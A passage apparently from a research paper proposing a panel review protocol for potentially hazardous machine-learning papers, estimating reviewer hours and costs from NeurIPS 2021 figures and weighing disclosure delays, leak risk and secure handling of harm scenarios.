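A reviewer might need an hour and a half to read and rate a paper, an hour to discuss it and half an hour to rate it again. With five reviewers, that is 15 hours per paper. Applying the protocol to the 265 papers that reviewers flagged at NeurIPS in 2021 would take about 4,000 hours, and applying it to all 9,122 submissions would take about 137,000. A conference would have enough reviewer time only for flagged papers, so the protocol would not address hazards that nobody notices. To save time, two reviewers could rate each flagged paper first, and three more could join only if the two disagree or either gives a high rating. At $100 an hour, the two-arm trial would cost about $576,000 in reviewers' time.

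Two rounds of review and a meeting could easily take three weeks, which is tolerable for most conference papers. But if a result reveals a weakness that attackers may already be using, waiting for the review to end would delay the warning to defenders, so a laboratory may have to tell them before the panel has finished.

More reviewers also means more people who could leak a dangerous result. If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking it, carelessly or deliberately, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five readers and 11% with twelve. The harm scenario is also sensitive, because it briefly explains how to misuse the paper. Organizers should store it securely and publish only the scores. They should also avoid sending such papers to AI systems on another company's servers. For the most dangerous results, two or three reviewers might read the full details while the others rate a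 description that omits them. This would lower the risk of a leak, but most of the panel would depend on those few readers for the facts.
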